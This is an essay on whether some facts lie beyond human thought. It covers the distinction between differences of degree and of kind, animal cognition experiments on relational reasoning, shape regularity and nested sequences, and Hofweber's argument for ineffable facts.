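# Qualitative gaps between minds and thoughts humans cannot attain

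## What it would mean for a thought to be out of human reach

Philosophers and scientists have long asked whether there are truths that no human could ever think. Being unable to think a truth is different from not having learned it. Someone who has never opened a chemistry book does not know why copper conducts electricity, but could find out in an afternoon. A truth beyond human reach would stay there however much people learned, and it is unclear whether any such truths exist or how people could tell if they did.

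A dog can see, smell and push the metal can it eats from, but it probably cannot conceive that the metal came from rock. David Wolpert suspects this of his own dog in an essay excerpted by the Santa Fe Institute (2022), where he is a professor. Looking at the can for longer would not give the dog the idea, and nothing in its life draws its attention to the lack. Perhaps people are in the same position with ideas whose existence they have never suspected.

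### Differences of degree and differences of kind

Two minds differ in degree if giving the weaker one more of a resource they share, such as memory, time or training, would close the gap. They differ in kind if no added amount would close it, because one mind lacks an ability or form of representation that the other has. A chess beginner who can find in an hour a move that a master sees at once differs from the master in degree. If a dog with a hundred times its present memory and a very patient teacher would still never form the idea of ore, then the dog and its owner differ in kind. Charles Darwin thought that the mental gap between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* entry).

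The American philosopher Mortimer Adler, who defended the opposite view for decades, used a simpler criterion. In his essay *Intellect* (Adler, 2020, reissued online), he explains that two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks altogether. A triangle differs in kind from a circle because it has angles, while two runways of different lengths differ only in degree. Adler recognized that this criterion was not enough, because ice, water and steam behave so differently that they seem to differ in kind, even though they are made of the same molecules and only the motion of those molecules varies. He called a difference in kind "superficial" when an underlying difference of degree causes it, and "radical" when none does. Under the resource test, a superficial difference counts as a difference of degree, since adding or removing heat turns ice into steam and back.

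Adler believed that human conceptual thought was radically different from anything in other animals. But he admitted that he could not offer a safe example of a radical difference elsewhere in nature, because he expected someone to find a difference of degree underlying it. *Identity and "The Difference"* (Economos, 1968), a commentary on Adler's 1967 book about human uniqueness, raised the further worry that a difference in kind may depend on the model people use to describe things. For example, a single molecule, unlike a collection of molecules, has no temperature, but that is because temperature is not defined for one molecule.

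Memory challenges the distinction more than either of these points does. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that humans are set apart by a general increase in how much information the mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. Their simplest example is the sequence ABAB. A learner who can hold only three items will encounter AB and ABA but never see that AB repeats. With room for a fourth item, the learner could find the pattern.

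Cantlon and Piantadosi make the point more exactly with a computer model of a learner that looks for the shortest program able to produce the sequence it has observed. Given "abbabbabb", the model can pair two b's, put an a in front and repeat the result three times. The same recipe can produce longer sequences of this kind, so the learner has found a rule. A rule helps only if it is shorter than the data, and sequences of fewer than about four or five items generally have no such rule. Even an ideal learner that could hold only sequences that short could do no better than memorise them. They also cite a related theorem that a machine whose working memory is smaller than log(log(*n*)), where *n* is the length of its input, can recognise only the simplest class of string patterns, which excludes the nested structures of human grammar. They conclude that differences in degree produce differences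 in kind.

On the resource test, the ABAB gap is a difference of degree, however abrupt it looks, because one more place in memory closes it. But the test gives a definite answer only after someone decides what counts as a resource, and that is difficult. Wolfram's *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* compares brains by their number of neurons and observes that language built by combining words seems possible with the roughly 100 billion neurons of a human but not with the 100 million of a cat. If neurons are a shared resource, a cat's lack of language may be a difference of degree, and so may almost any other difference between two brains. If the only resources that count are ones a cat could receive and still be a cat, such as more lessons or a longer life, the same gap looks like a difference of kind.

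Experiments do not easily settle the matter either, as the entry on uniquely human cognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science acknowledges. Pigeons once seemed unable to learn the rule "choose the one that matches" and appeared to memorise particular displays instead. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) describes experiments that trained pigeons with three stimuli, where earlier studies had used two, and made them peck the sample twenty times before the choices appeared. These pigeons applied the rule to new stimuli about as well as monkeys did, which showed that the apparent gap in ability had come from the procedure.

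Researchers still disagree about whether memory for order separates humans from other animals. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals and found that the animals kept confusing, for example, a red light followed by a green one with the reverse, sometimes after thousands of trials. They suggested that this might mark a divide between humans and other animals. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, suspected that the animals struggled because the sequences were arbitrary, so they built a task in which the order visibly mattered. An experimenter dropped two things into an opaque tube. If a ball of paper towel went in first and a treat second, the towel caught the treat, and the animal could get it by pointing at the tube. After any other sequence,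 the right choice was a box with a lesser reward.

No chimpanzee learned this within the planned 300 trials, but one learned it after 324. Reindl and colleagues took that success, and humans' better performance when the order made causal sense, as a sign that earlier studies had exaggerated the gap. In *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) replied that apes and monkeys had again struggled with something humans learn quickly. One chimpanzee's success is weak evidence for either side. The two chimpanzees who reached the test in the arbitrary version never finished it, so the most important comparison for apes could not be made. A failure at 300 trials also doesn't show whether the animal needed 24 more or would never have succeeded.

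### Five things that can be out of reach

Even given the distinction between degree and kind, "out of reach" has several meanings, and a thought can be out of a mind's reach in one sense but not in the others.

The thing out of reach may be an experience. In *Luca in the dog park*, Levine estimates that his dog Luca has a sense of smell at least 10,000 times as acute as his own. He could find out which chemical compounds Luca detects around the edge of the park, and state many truths about them, without experiencing the smells. People disagree about whether he would then have anything left to know.

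A fact can be out of a creature's reach because the creature cannot represent it in thought or language. The philosopher Thomas Hofweber calls such a fact ineffable for that kind of creature. His example in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation* (2016) is the squirrel outside his office window, which cannot represent the fact that social media are central to present-day marketing. Ineffable facts need not be mystical, since this one is ordinary to people.

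There may also be questions that a creature cannot ask. We can ask whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived was odd or even, although nobody will find out because too little evidence survives. Hofweber contrasts this with a deeper ignorance, in which one cannot even ask whether a fact holds. Every ineffable fact has a corresponding question that cannot be asked. Wolpert's longer essay *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) gives a more extreme example, the single-celled paramecium, which cannot conceive of a question at all.

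People may be able to state and use a theory that they cannot intuit. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) distinguishes representational access, the ability to state or model something accurately whether or not it feels intelligible, from imaginative understanding, an immediate, intuitive grasp of what a representation means. Its clearest example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can work out that it has 16 corners and 32 edges, and can calculate how it would look when projected into three dimensions, but probably none of them can picture it as they picture a cube. Similarly, satellite navigation in phones relies on an accurate theory of curved space-time, but nobody imagines curved space-time as easily as a falling apple.

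Boudry and colleagues drew this distinction because they thought that defenders of permanent human limits, such as Colin McGinn, Jerry Fodor and Noam Chomsky, often confused the two. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, yet the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understood it. Physicists have a theory of it even though it baffles them, so bafflement doesn't prove that a subject is closed to human thought. Imaginative understanding also grows with practice. A beginner has to trust the calculation, while an expert often senses that a result is wrong before working it out.

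Finally, an argument may be too long or too tangled to follow, even if every part of it is familiar. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that adults have a very limited ability to understand clauses nested inside clauses. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" is grammatical, but most readers get lost in it even though they know every word. Length alone can also make an argument impossible to follow. Suppose a proof has a billion steps, each simple enough for a schoolchild. A reader who checked one step a second without sleeping would need almost 32 years, and would forget the early steps long before finishing.

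### Limits in principle, limits in practice, and whose limits they are

The billion-step proof is out of reach in practice. Hofweber's own example of such a limit is everybody's telephone numbers. No one could hold them all in mind, but each number is easy to think, and the only obstacle is how many a person can represent at once. Ineffable facts, as he defines them, would stay out of reach "even with more time and memory". His definition matches the resource test, since a limit in principle is one that added resources would not lift.

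People can have a practical limit without noticing it. To a learner who is one item short of seeing ABAB, the sequence looks patternless. So the fact that people have never noticed a limit does not show that they have none. If they did discover one, it might be only a practical limit and not one of principle.

Whether a thought is out of reach also depends on whether we mean the bare brain or the brain with what Boudry and colleagues call its "scaffolds", which include writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and other people. Human eyes do not detect X-rays, but film turns them into something eyes can see. No scientist could model the Earth's climate unaided. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle, but the physicists in the very large collaboration that detected it do together. To show how badly a judgment about bare brains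 can mislead, Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrials who studied humans 40,000 years ago and concluded that creatures who evolved among slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, even though human biology has not changed much since then.

This is good evidence that people should be slow to declare a subject beyond human reach. It cannot show that every subject is within reach, because the examples include only limits that people got past. Boudry and colleagues accept that inquiry might one day stop, but they think it is more likely to slow down, like someone wading into a swamp, than to halt abruptly.

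The examples are also more convincing for representational access than for imaginative understanding. A thousand physicists can divide a theory and its measurements among themselves, but it is less clear that they can divide an intuitive grasp, which seems to be something one person has or lacks. Boudry and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, consider it a prejudice to think that understanding belongs only to individuals. Yet when they explain how intuition for quantum mechanics improves, they describe individual physicists picking up metaphors and getting used to the mathematics over years. A species could therefore keep adding to what it can state accurately while less and less of it made intuitive sense to each member.

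### What the question means for realism

The question matters because it bears on realism, the view that the world is the way it is regardless of what anyone thinks about it. Hofweber argues that if realism is true, which facts obtain is a separate matter from which facts humans can represent, so an exact match between the two would be surprising and would need an explanation. Idealists, who hold that reality depends in some way on minds, can offer one, but few philosophers are willing to accept idealism. Most realists therefore have some reason to expect that there are facts no human could think. The argument doesn't show how many such facts there are or what they concern, and there might be another way to explain the match. Still, it challenges anyone who holds both that the world doesn't depend on human minds and that human minds can, in principle, represent all of it.

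## Apes, monkeys, crows and children on tests of abstract relations

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin called the mental gap between humans and other animals enormous, but a difference of degree. He thought it would stay immense even if breeders improved an ape as much as they had improved the dog over the wolf. In calling the difference one of degree, he was making a point about how it arose. John Locke had written in 1690 that general ideas put "a perfect distinction betwixt Man and Brutes". Darwin answered that a child's capacity for abstract thought grows so gradually that nobody can say at what age it begins. He saw no great improbability in that capacity having evolved by small steps too. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) recounts this history and adds that Darwin knew of no good evidence of abstraction in any animal.

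In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), the psychologists Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued that Darwin was wrong. They described "a significant discontinuity in the degree to which" humans and other animals can approximate the "higher-order, systematic, relational capabilities of a physical symbol system". The same journal published Wasserman's reply along with many others.

A physical symbol system, a term from the computer scientist Allen Newell, combines separate symbols into structured expressions and applies rules to the form of those expressions. In "John loves Mary", the symbols for John, Mary and loving each stay intact, so the same symbols can also form "Mary loves John". The system represents a role, such as the one who loves, separately from whoever fills it, so it can apply a rule to things it hasn't encountered before. For pebbles and planets alike, if one is larger than a second and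 the second is larger than a third, the first is larger than the third.

On this view, no brain is a perfect symbol system, but human thought often comes close, and other animals have some features of such a system. Scrub-jays remember what food they hid, where and when, and can update one of these memories without disrupting the others. A monkey that can represent one animal as dominating another can probably represent the reverse. But Penn and colleagues hold that only humans reinterpret the relations they perceive in terms of roles, and reason about relations between relations. They find no evidence, for example, that any animal understands what "mother of" has in common with "father of", or how either relates to "grandmother of".

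Wasserman thought the thesis inconsistent because it says that human and animal minds differ in kind, but also that they differ in how closely they approximate a symbol system. Penn and colleagues answered that "kind" and "degree" apply at different levels of description. Minds' representations approximate a symbol system to varying degrees, and only minds that come very close show certain kinds of reasoning. They also granted, in a note, that all biological differences are ultimately a matter of degree. So we can't tell from the word "discontinuity" alone whether more of some shared resource would close the gap. Penn and colleagues addressed that question separately, claiming that a bigger brain or more processing capacity alone probably could not have produced human relational reasoning.

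### Same, different and how varied a display looks

Psychologists often test animals' grasp of relations with the relational match-to-sample task. An animal sees a sample pair, say AA, where each letter stands for a picture, and chooses between two other pairs, BB and CD. The right answer is BB because both it and the sample consist of two identical pictures, even though they have no picture in common. If the sample is EF, the animal should choose GH, not JJ.

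In a simpler task, subjects judge only whether the items in one display are the same or different. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* describes this as judging a first-order relation, which holds between things, whereas analogy requires second-order relations, which hold between relations. Parrots, dolphins, baboons and pigeons have passed the simpler task with two items. In 2008, Penn and colleagues and their commentators reported more mixed results on the relational task.

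| Animals | Pictures in the sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees with some training in symbols | 2 | Passed |
| Three orangutans and a gorilla without such training | 2 | Passed |
| Baboons | 16, and as few as 3 or 4 | Passed |
| Baboons | 2 | Fell to chance when the two pictures differed |
| Pigeons | 16 | Passed |
| Rhesus monkeys | 2 | Stayed at chance over thousands of trials |

Training can take a very long time, even on the simpler task. One group of baboons had already learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and non-food. They then needed an average of 14,576 further trials to judge with 80% accuracy whether two new objects belonged to the same category.

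Penn and colleagues think that none of these successes proves an understanding of sameness, because an animal could get the right answers more simply, by choosing the display whose variety is closest to the sample's. Wasserman and his collaborators had found that entropy, a measure of variety from information theory, predicts how animals do on same-different tasks. A display's entropy, in bits, is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the types of picture in it, where *p* is the fraction of the pictures that are of a given type. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0, since *p* is 1, and 16 different pictures have an entropy of 4 bits, since each has a *p* of 1/16 and contributes 4/16. A pair of pictures has an entropy of 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

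An animal that judges by variety should therefore find large displays easy and mismatched pairs hard. Joël Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people on displays of 16 pictures, then reduced the displays to two pictures. The people did about as well as before. The baboons also did as well as before when the two pictures matched, since a matching pair has the same entropy as 16 identical pictures. When the two pictures differed, which lowered the entropy from 4 bits to 1, the baboons fell to chance. Two baboons are very few, but the entropy explanation predicts this pattern, which would be odd if the baboons had been using the concept "different".

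Most people distinguish "same" from "different" more sharply. They would say that a display of 15 apples and one pear contains different things because of the pear, even though its entropy, about 0.34 bits, is closer to that of 16 apples than to that of a mismatched pair.

The entropy explanation doesn't fit some monkeys well. In their commentary, Thompson and Flemming described rhesus monkeys that had learned to tell six identical pictures from six different ones. When the experimenters reduced the displays to two pictures, the monkeys did not get worse, and they had no particular difficulty with mismatched pairs. But they failed the relational task. Thompson and Flemming argued that if comparing variety were enough to pass it, monkeys that could judge pairs should have passed. They thought chimpanzees succeed because training with tokens gives them something like a label for "same" and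 another for "different", which they can then match.

Some evidence suggests that learning symbols or labels helps with this task. Of the five chimpanzees in the best-known experiment, the four with earlier training in symbols passed and the one without it failed. Three-year-old children choose at random, but do much better if the experimenter calls a matching pair something like "double." Labels cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the three orangutans and the gorilla passed without them.

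Penn and colleagues replied that noticing the small difference in entropy between two pairs may require more sensitivity or processing capacity than monkeys have. They may be right, but this makes the entropy explanation hard to refute, because it can now account for both success and failure. Their better argument, which doesn't depend on this reply, is that passing a task doesn't prove an animal reasoned about relations if it could have passed by judging variety. For the same reason, the apes' success doesn't prove that they weren't reasoning about relations.

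### Analogies, scale models and hidden causes

Analogies are harder to solve by judging how varied the items are. Martin-Ordas (2025), in *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees*, gives the example "duck is to duckling as tiger is to what?" To answer "cub", one has to apply the parent-offspring relation from the first pair to the second. Preschool children often answer "duckling", according to *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees*, because they go by how similar the objects are and miss the relation.

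In 2008 the only evidence that an animal could understand analogies came from a chimpanzee named Sarah. Researchers reported in 1981 that she could judge that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener, and could also complete analogies between geometric figures. In 2001 a more careful study of the geometric problems found that she had been counting the number of changes between figures, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling. Nobody has repeated the padlock result, with Sarah or any other animal. She also knew the objects well from earlier work, so it is hard to tell how she solved the problem.

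*Recursive sequence generation in crows* (Liao, Brecht and colleagues, 2022) lists analogical reasoning among the abilities of crows. Such reports need careful reading, because the problem of variety also applies to any that depend on match-to-sample tasks.

Using a scale model also requires a relation between relations, because the model's layout has to stand for the layout of a larger place. Seven chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide a miniature can of soda behind one of four miniature objects in a model, and then looked for the real can in the full-sized space. Six of the seven beat chance when they got the reward only for searching in the right place first. But each miniature resembled the real object it stood for, so a chimpanzee could succeed by matching objects that looked alike. When the hiding places looked the same and differed only in position, two of the seven beat chance.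 Even those two might have learned the four positions one at a time, because the positions never changed. Children can generally use scale models by age five, although some younger children fail when position is the only guide.

Penn and colleagues also deny that animals reason about unobservable causes, such as gravity. The usual test is a tube containing a trap, and the animal has to move food away from the trap to get it out. In *why are we so odd?!*, the slides of a later talk, Penn reports that one of four capuchin monkeys learned this within 120 trials and one of seven chimpanzees within 100, and that both then failed a control task. Rooks learned faster. In one study, one of seven rooks also solved new tubes that shared no visible feature with the first. When other researchers repeated the test with seven more rooks, none did.

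Wasserman complained that Penn and colleagues had rejected every task that animals pass but had not said what kind of success they would accept. They replied by proposing a set of non-verbal experiments, and in the talk Penn predicts that no animal will pass a task that requires second-order relations. The prediction is bold because one clear success would refute it. Results up to then support it only moderately, because many of the failures involved only a few animals and at most a few hundred trials.

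### Squares with one corner out of place

In *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons* (2021), Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues looked for a distinctively human trait in a task much simpler than analogy. They showed people six four-sided shapes, one of which had a corner out of place. People found the odd shape much more easily when the other five were regular, like squares, than when they were irregular, even though the corner had moved by the same distance. French kindergarten children and Himba adults in Namibia who had never been to school also showed this effect.

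Baboons did not benefit from a shape's regularity. According to the Collège de France (2021), they learned to pick out a faulty square no faster than any other faulty shape. After more than 8,000 trials they were still right only about half the time, though that is well above the one in six expected from guessing among six shapes. A neural network that models how the brain recognises objects predicted their choices well. To predict people's choices, the researchers had to add symbolic information, such as the number of right angles and parallel sides. They concluded that humans describe shapes to themselves in symbols as well as seeing them, and that this might be unique to humans.

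Two crows have passed a test of geometric regularity. In *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025) trained the birds, both male carrion crows, to peck the odd one out among six shapes, such as a crescent among stars. The training never required them to pick one four-sided shape out from other four-sided shapes. When they first had to do this, one crow was right in 48.3% of 60 trials and the other in 56.7%, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. Over hundreds more trials, both did better the more regular the shapes were. This pattern appeared from the early trials, so it did not come from practice with these shapes.

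In NHPR's *A crow's math skills include geometry* (2025), Andreas Nieder said that before the crow study "there was no single animal that demonstrated this capability". Sablé-Meyer said in the same report that baboons are "so much closer to us" and had much more training.

Differences in the tests and training make the crows and baboons harder to compare. The displaced corner moved by 75% of the average distance between corners for the crows but only 33% for the baboons, so the fault was much easier for the crows to see. To move on in training, the crows also had to score 75% in five consecutive sessions, while the baboons had to reach 80% but not in consecutive sessions. Schmidbauer and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule may have taught the crows to look more closely. The same problem arose with the pigeons that seemed unable to learn a matching rule until experimenters changed the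 training.

The crow results are good evidence that an advantage for regular shapes is not unique to humans. They are weaker evidence that crows represent a square as a figure with four right angles and two pairs of parallel sides. Several animals are sensitive to symmetry, which would make a distorted square stand out more than a distorted irregular shape. Schmidbauer and colleagues reply that symmetry is only one part of regularity, and that crows can also compare the lengths of lines. Fitting the baboon study's two models to the crows' choices could show whether the symbolic model is needed to explain them.

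### Brackets inside brackets

Many people have thought language the most likely place to find a difference of kind. In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch suggested that the only uniquely human part of the language faculty was recursion, which means embedding one structure inside another of the same kind. In a nested sentence such as "the mouse the cat chased ran", the verbs come in the reverse order to their subjects.

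In 2020, Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues devised a test, without words, of whether participants could learn to nest one pair of brackets inside another. Here, a capital letter stands for an opening bracket and the same letter in lower case for its closing partner. Participants learned to touch four brackets on a screen in a fixed order, such as C A a c, and then learned a second order, C B b c. The test showed A, a, B and b together for the first time. Participants who had learned the nesting should touch A B b a or B A a b. Those who had learned only that opening brackets come first should be just as likely to touch them in a crossed order, such as A B a b. Those who strung together familiar neighbours might touch A a B b.

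Adults in the United States, Tsimane' adults from the Bolivian Amazon and American children all produced nested orders. Children aged three to four did so in around 40% of trials. Rhesus monkeys at first gave nested and crossed orders equally often. After training on two more lists, they favoured nested orders and could also produce them with new brackets.

Liao and colleagues gave the same test to two carrion crows, which needed an average of eight days to learn each list. The crows got a reward for any order on the test trials, so they could not learn to nest from the test. Of 212 responses, 80 were nested, 38 crossed and 17 strung together, and the rest fitted none of these patterns. Two of the 24 possible orders are nested, so random pecking would have produced about 8% nested responses. The crows produced 38%, which is close to the children's rate and higher than the monkeys' on their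 first attempt.

However, a crow that had learned only to peck opening brackets first, and otherwise pecked at random, would produce nested and crossed orders equally often, so comparing those two orders is more informative. One crow clearly preferred nested orders, producing 47 of them and 16 crossed. The other produced 33 nested and 22 crossed, and chance alone would give a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five.

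A crow could also produce a nested order without noticing the nesting. In training, a always came straight after A, and b straight after B. If the crow pecks the two opening brackets first, A and then B, and follows B with b out of habit, only a is left, and the result is A B b a. More generally, animals can learn long sequences of behaviour one step at a time. *Sequences and animal intelligence* describes how an animal responds to one situation, its response brings about another, and it responds to that in turn. Fish can learn to drive a vehicle to a pink target this way, so a long correct sequence does not by itself show that the animal represents the structure of the whole.

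Liao and colleagues therefore moved to three pairs. They trained the crows on two nested lists of six brackets and then mixed the pairs in new ways. In some mixtures, such as two outermost pairs with one middle pair, no closing bracket had ever come directly after its partner in training, and two pairs competed for the same position, so habit and position would be little help. The crows still nested 266 of 863 responses to these mixtures (31%), compared with less than 1% expected from random pecking. On easier mixtures, in which each pair kept its old position, they nested 65%. Across all the three-pair tests, about 1% of responses were crossed. This is much stronger evidence than the first experiment, and it is hard to explain unless the crows had learned something about closing the latest bracket first.

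Penn and colleagues could accept all this and keep their thesis. The two brackets of a pair had the same colour and matching shapes, so a crow could see which belonged together. A verb does not look or sound like its subject, and the two are connected by their roles in the sentence. Learning rules about roles may need different abilities from learning rules about visible likeness, and the bracket tests involve only likeness.

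The tests also leave open how far the crows' nesting extends. Recursion is powerful because someone who has learned to put one clause inside another can add a third and a fourth, up to the limits of memory. Liao and colleagues trained the crows on three pairs before testing them on three, partly because even children find it hard to move to a deeper level unaided. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, tested that step in human adults. The adults scored well above chance on new sequences of six and eight items, which were more deeply nested than those they had practised on. In an earlier study, a single monkey generalised to some extent from four items to six.

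Ferrigno and colleagues found that the adults handled nesting with a queue, a memory that returns the earliest item first. A computer would normally use a stack, which returns the latest item first. To reverse the order with a queue, the adults had to run through the list from the front each time to find the item they needed. These runs got shorter as they worked back towards the start of the list, and so did their pauses between touches. Adults also found nested sequences harder than crossed ones, although the standard ranking of grammars counts crossed sequences as more complex.

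People succeeded on this task by remembering a list in the ordinary way and applying a rule about what order to read it in. Ferrigno and colleagues think that many participants worked out such a rule explicitly, something like "put the reds in the reverse order to the blues", and that others never did. They doubt that people process sentences in the same way. But if the human advantage on the bracket task comes from forming and applying a rule, researchers who look for a special nesting mechanism in animals may be looking for something that people don't use on this task either.

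### Extinct relatives, missing lessons and larger memories

Humans do so much better on these tests partly because the species in between are extinct. Penn and colleagues acknowledge that there would be no significant discontinuity if every organism that ever lived were still alive. One of their commentators added that the size of a gap depends on the species on both sides of it. About 40,000 years ago, humans still shared the planet with Neanderthals and with *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative in Indonesia, and the gap between humans and the species with the next closest mind was presumably much smaller. If the great apes die out, the gap will grow again, even if the minds of the surviving species stay the same.

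This explains why the gap looks so abrupt, but it doesn't show whether more memory or training would close it. A chain of intermediate organisms also connects humans to oak trees through a common ancestor, but we wouldn't infer from this that oaks have a small degree of a mathematician's ability.

Wasserman attributes the difference to experience. He compares newborn babies to newly hatched pigeons: both move clumsily, barely see or hear, cannot speak, and show no sign of reasoning about relations. The babies will grow up to make analogies, but nobody knows which experiences that takes, and no pigeon has ever had them. Some researchers credit human culture and language more broadly.

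Several results in this section favour Wasserman. The monkeys began to nest brackets after more training, and the one chimpanzee that succeeded in Reindl and colleagues' study did so only after extra trials. But the rhesus monkeys are a serious problem for the idea that training explains everything. They had the same kind of symbol training as the chimpanzees, followed by thousands of trials, and still failed. Penn and colleagues accept that rearing matters a great deal, but they argue that the human brain must be different from the start, since only children get so much out of a human upbringing.

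Cantlon and Piantadosi think the difference lies in how much information a brain can hold and process. Matching AA to BB shows how this could work. Comparing the two pairs as relations requires keeping in mind either four pictures or two relations and the likeness between them. Comparing how varied two displays look requires only a rough impression of each. A mind with little capacity might therefore go by variety because it can't hold enough information to compare the relations.

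There is evidence that working memory capacity matters. *The prefrontal cortex* estimates that a chimpanzee can hold about two items in working memory and a human adult about seven. It also reports that rhesus monkeys needed more than three months of daily practice to carry out a three-move plan correctly 90% of the time. In the bracket experiments, children with more working memory produced more nested sequences, and the crows became less consistent towards the end of longer sequences.

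According to *The prefrontal cortex*, the two items a chimpanzee can hold in memory are no more than a five-year-old child can hold, which suggests that the two are roughly equal. Yet five-year-olds use scale models and simple maps, and many four-year-olds can say where a tree's knee would be if it had one. If children and chimpanzees can hold about the same number of items, that number cannot be what separates them. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that by capacity they mean the flow of information through the whole mind, which a count of items measures only crudely. A child who takes in slightly more every second will have learned far more after five years. But it is harder to say what result would count against this broader notion of capacity.

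Penn and colleagues think evolution is unlikely to have produced relational reasoning just by enlarging the brain. They infer this from the difficulty of building LISA, a computer model that Holyoak created with John Hummel. LISA is a network of simple units that represents "John loves Mary" by timing. The units for John are active together with those for the one who loves, and at another moment the units for Mary are active together with those for the one loved. Because the pairings are temporary, the network can swap John and Mary without altering what either stands for. To do this, its designers had to add a separate system on top of a simpler memory that stores each combination as a single blend. The inference seems weak, because a different design might not need a separate system.

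Birds, whose line separated from ours more than 320 million years ago, have shown two abilities that were supposed to be unique to humans, the advantage for regular shapes and the nesting of brackets. Monkeys managed the bracket task once they had more practice. Humans and other animals seem to differ only in degree in these abilities. They may differ in kind in reasoning about roles that have no common appearance. The only reported success by an animal is Sarah's, which is poor evidence. But the other animals' failures do not establish a difference of kind, because they could be due to limited working memory, and nobody can give a chimpanzee a larger working memory and test it again.

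*A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin's-Mistake Debate* tries to end the dispute by defining continuity formally, and concludes in favour of Penn and colleagues. A definition can make the question precise, but the answer still depends on what animals can do, which some feasible experiments could help establish. Ferrigno and colleagues give high priority to testing whether animals and young children trained only on two nested pairs can go on to three. If they fail, the next step would be to train them on three pairs and test them on four. An animal that needed new training at each depth would be learning something different from an adult who, after a few examples, could continue to whatever depth memory allowed.

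## What a squirrel cannot represent, and what follows for humans

A squirrel living on a window sill in Athens cannot represent the fact that there is an economic crisis in Greece, even if the sill belongs to the unemployment office. Hofweber uses this example in *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis*, a two-part essay on Oxford University Press's blog. Humans can represent the crisis, but gods or aliens might see humans as limited in the same way as the squirrel, because they can represent facts that no human could think or state.

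This is an argument from analogy, the inference that humans have limits they cannot see because other animals have such limits. It has five steps:

1. Some facts are ineffable for squirrels, such as the fact that there is an economic crisis in Greece.
2. Human minds resemble squirrels' minds in the respects that put those facts out of a squirrel's reach.
3. So there could be a being that represents facts no human could represent, as humans represent facts no squirrel could.
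4. Those facts obtain whether or not such a being exists.
5. So there are probably facts that are ineffable for humans.

Realists should readily accept step 4. Greece would still have its crisis if the only animals left were squirrels, which cannot represent it. Likewise, a fact that only an alien could state would still be a fact if there were no aliens.

Step 3 is harder to assess because we can easily imagine it whether or not it is true. We can picture an alien who says "humans cannot represent the fact that" and finishes the sentence in words nobody understands, but this doesn't show that there is such a fact. We can also picture a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, and Euclid proved that there isn't one. The argument therefore depends on the first two steps, which require that squirrels have a limit of the right sort and that people are like them in the relevant respects.

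### Whether the squirrel's limit is one of principle

Cognitive closure is McGinn's term for a mind's inability, by its constitution, to grasp some property or theory. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, set out three conditions for it. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind. Our inability to see past the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because any creature in our position would share it. Second, the obstacle must be one of principle, so that more time, interest or money would not remove it. Third, it must be complete, so that the mind cannot produce any true theory of the thing.

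A squirrel's ignorance of economics plainly meets the first and last of these conditions, but it is less clear whether that ignorance is a matter of principle. Hofweber, in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, uses grains of sand to illustrate a limit that is not a matter of principle. The Earth has about 10²⁴ grains, so a list of the distances between every two of them would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ entries. No one will ever think the fact that the whole list expresses, but only because the list is too long, as a list of everybody's telephone numbers would be. Hofweber calls such a fact de facto ineffable. His argument is about completely ineffable facts, which humans could not think no matter how much time and memory they had.

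This makes one of Hofweber's illustrations less helpful than it looks. He points out that human brains are much larger than squirrels' brains but much smaller than a brain the size of a truck. If a truck-sized brain only held more and ran for longer, anything its owner could represent that humans can't would be only de facto ineffable for us. The illustration supports Hofweber only if the larger brain can also represent things in a new way.

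He suggests a test for whether a fact is completely ineffable. Suppose a being that can represent the fact has also mastered a human language and tries as hard as it can to tell people the fact. If it could succeed, the fact is not completely ineffable. A fact about an object people have never come across would not be completely ineffable, because the being could give them a name for the object, and they could use it as people now use the name "Socrates", which reached them through a long chain of others who spoke of him. The same may be true of an unfamiliar property. The being could give people a word for it, which might let them state the fact even if they didn't understand what they were stating.

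Borrowed words would not help if the difficulty lay in the structure of the thought. In the simplest sentences, people say that an object has a property, but not every fact fits that form. "The street is wet because it rained", for example, joins two sentences with "because". Human minds happen to have that structure, but Hofweber sees no reason to expect that they have every structure that facts might require. If some facts require a structure that people lack, no being could explain those facts to them.

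The squirrel is a poor example of a creature that misses a fact because of the fact's structure. "Greece is in an economic crisis" has about the simplest structure a sentence can have. The squirrel misses this fact because it lacks the concepts of an economy and a crisis, and it can't borrow them because it has no language. The example shows that a creature without language can miss a simply structured fact, but Hofweber needs it to be likely that creatures with language miss facts whose structure they can't represent.

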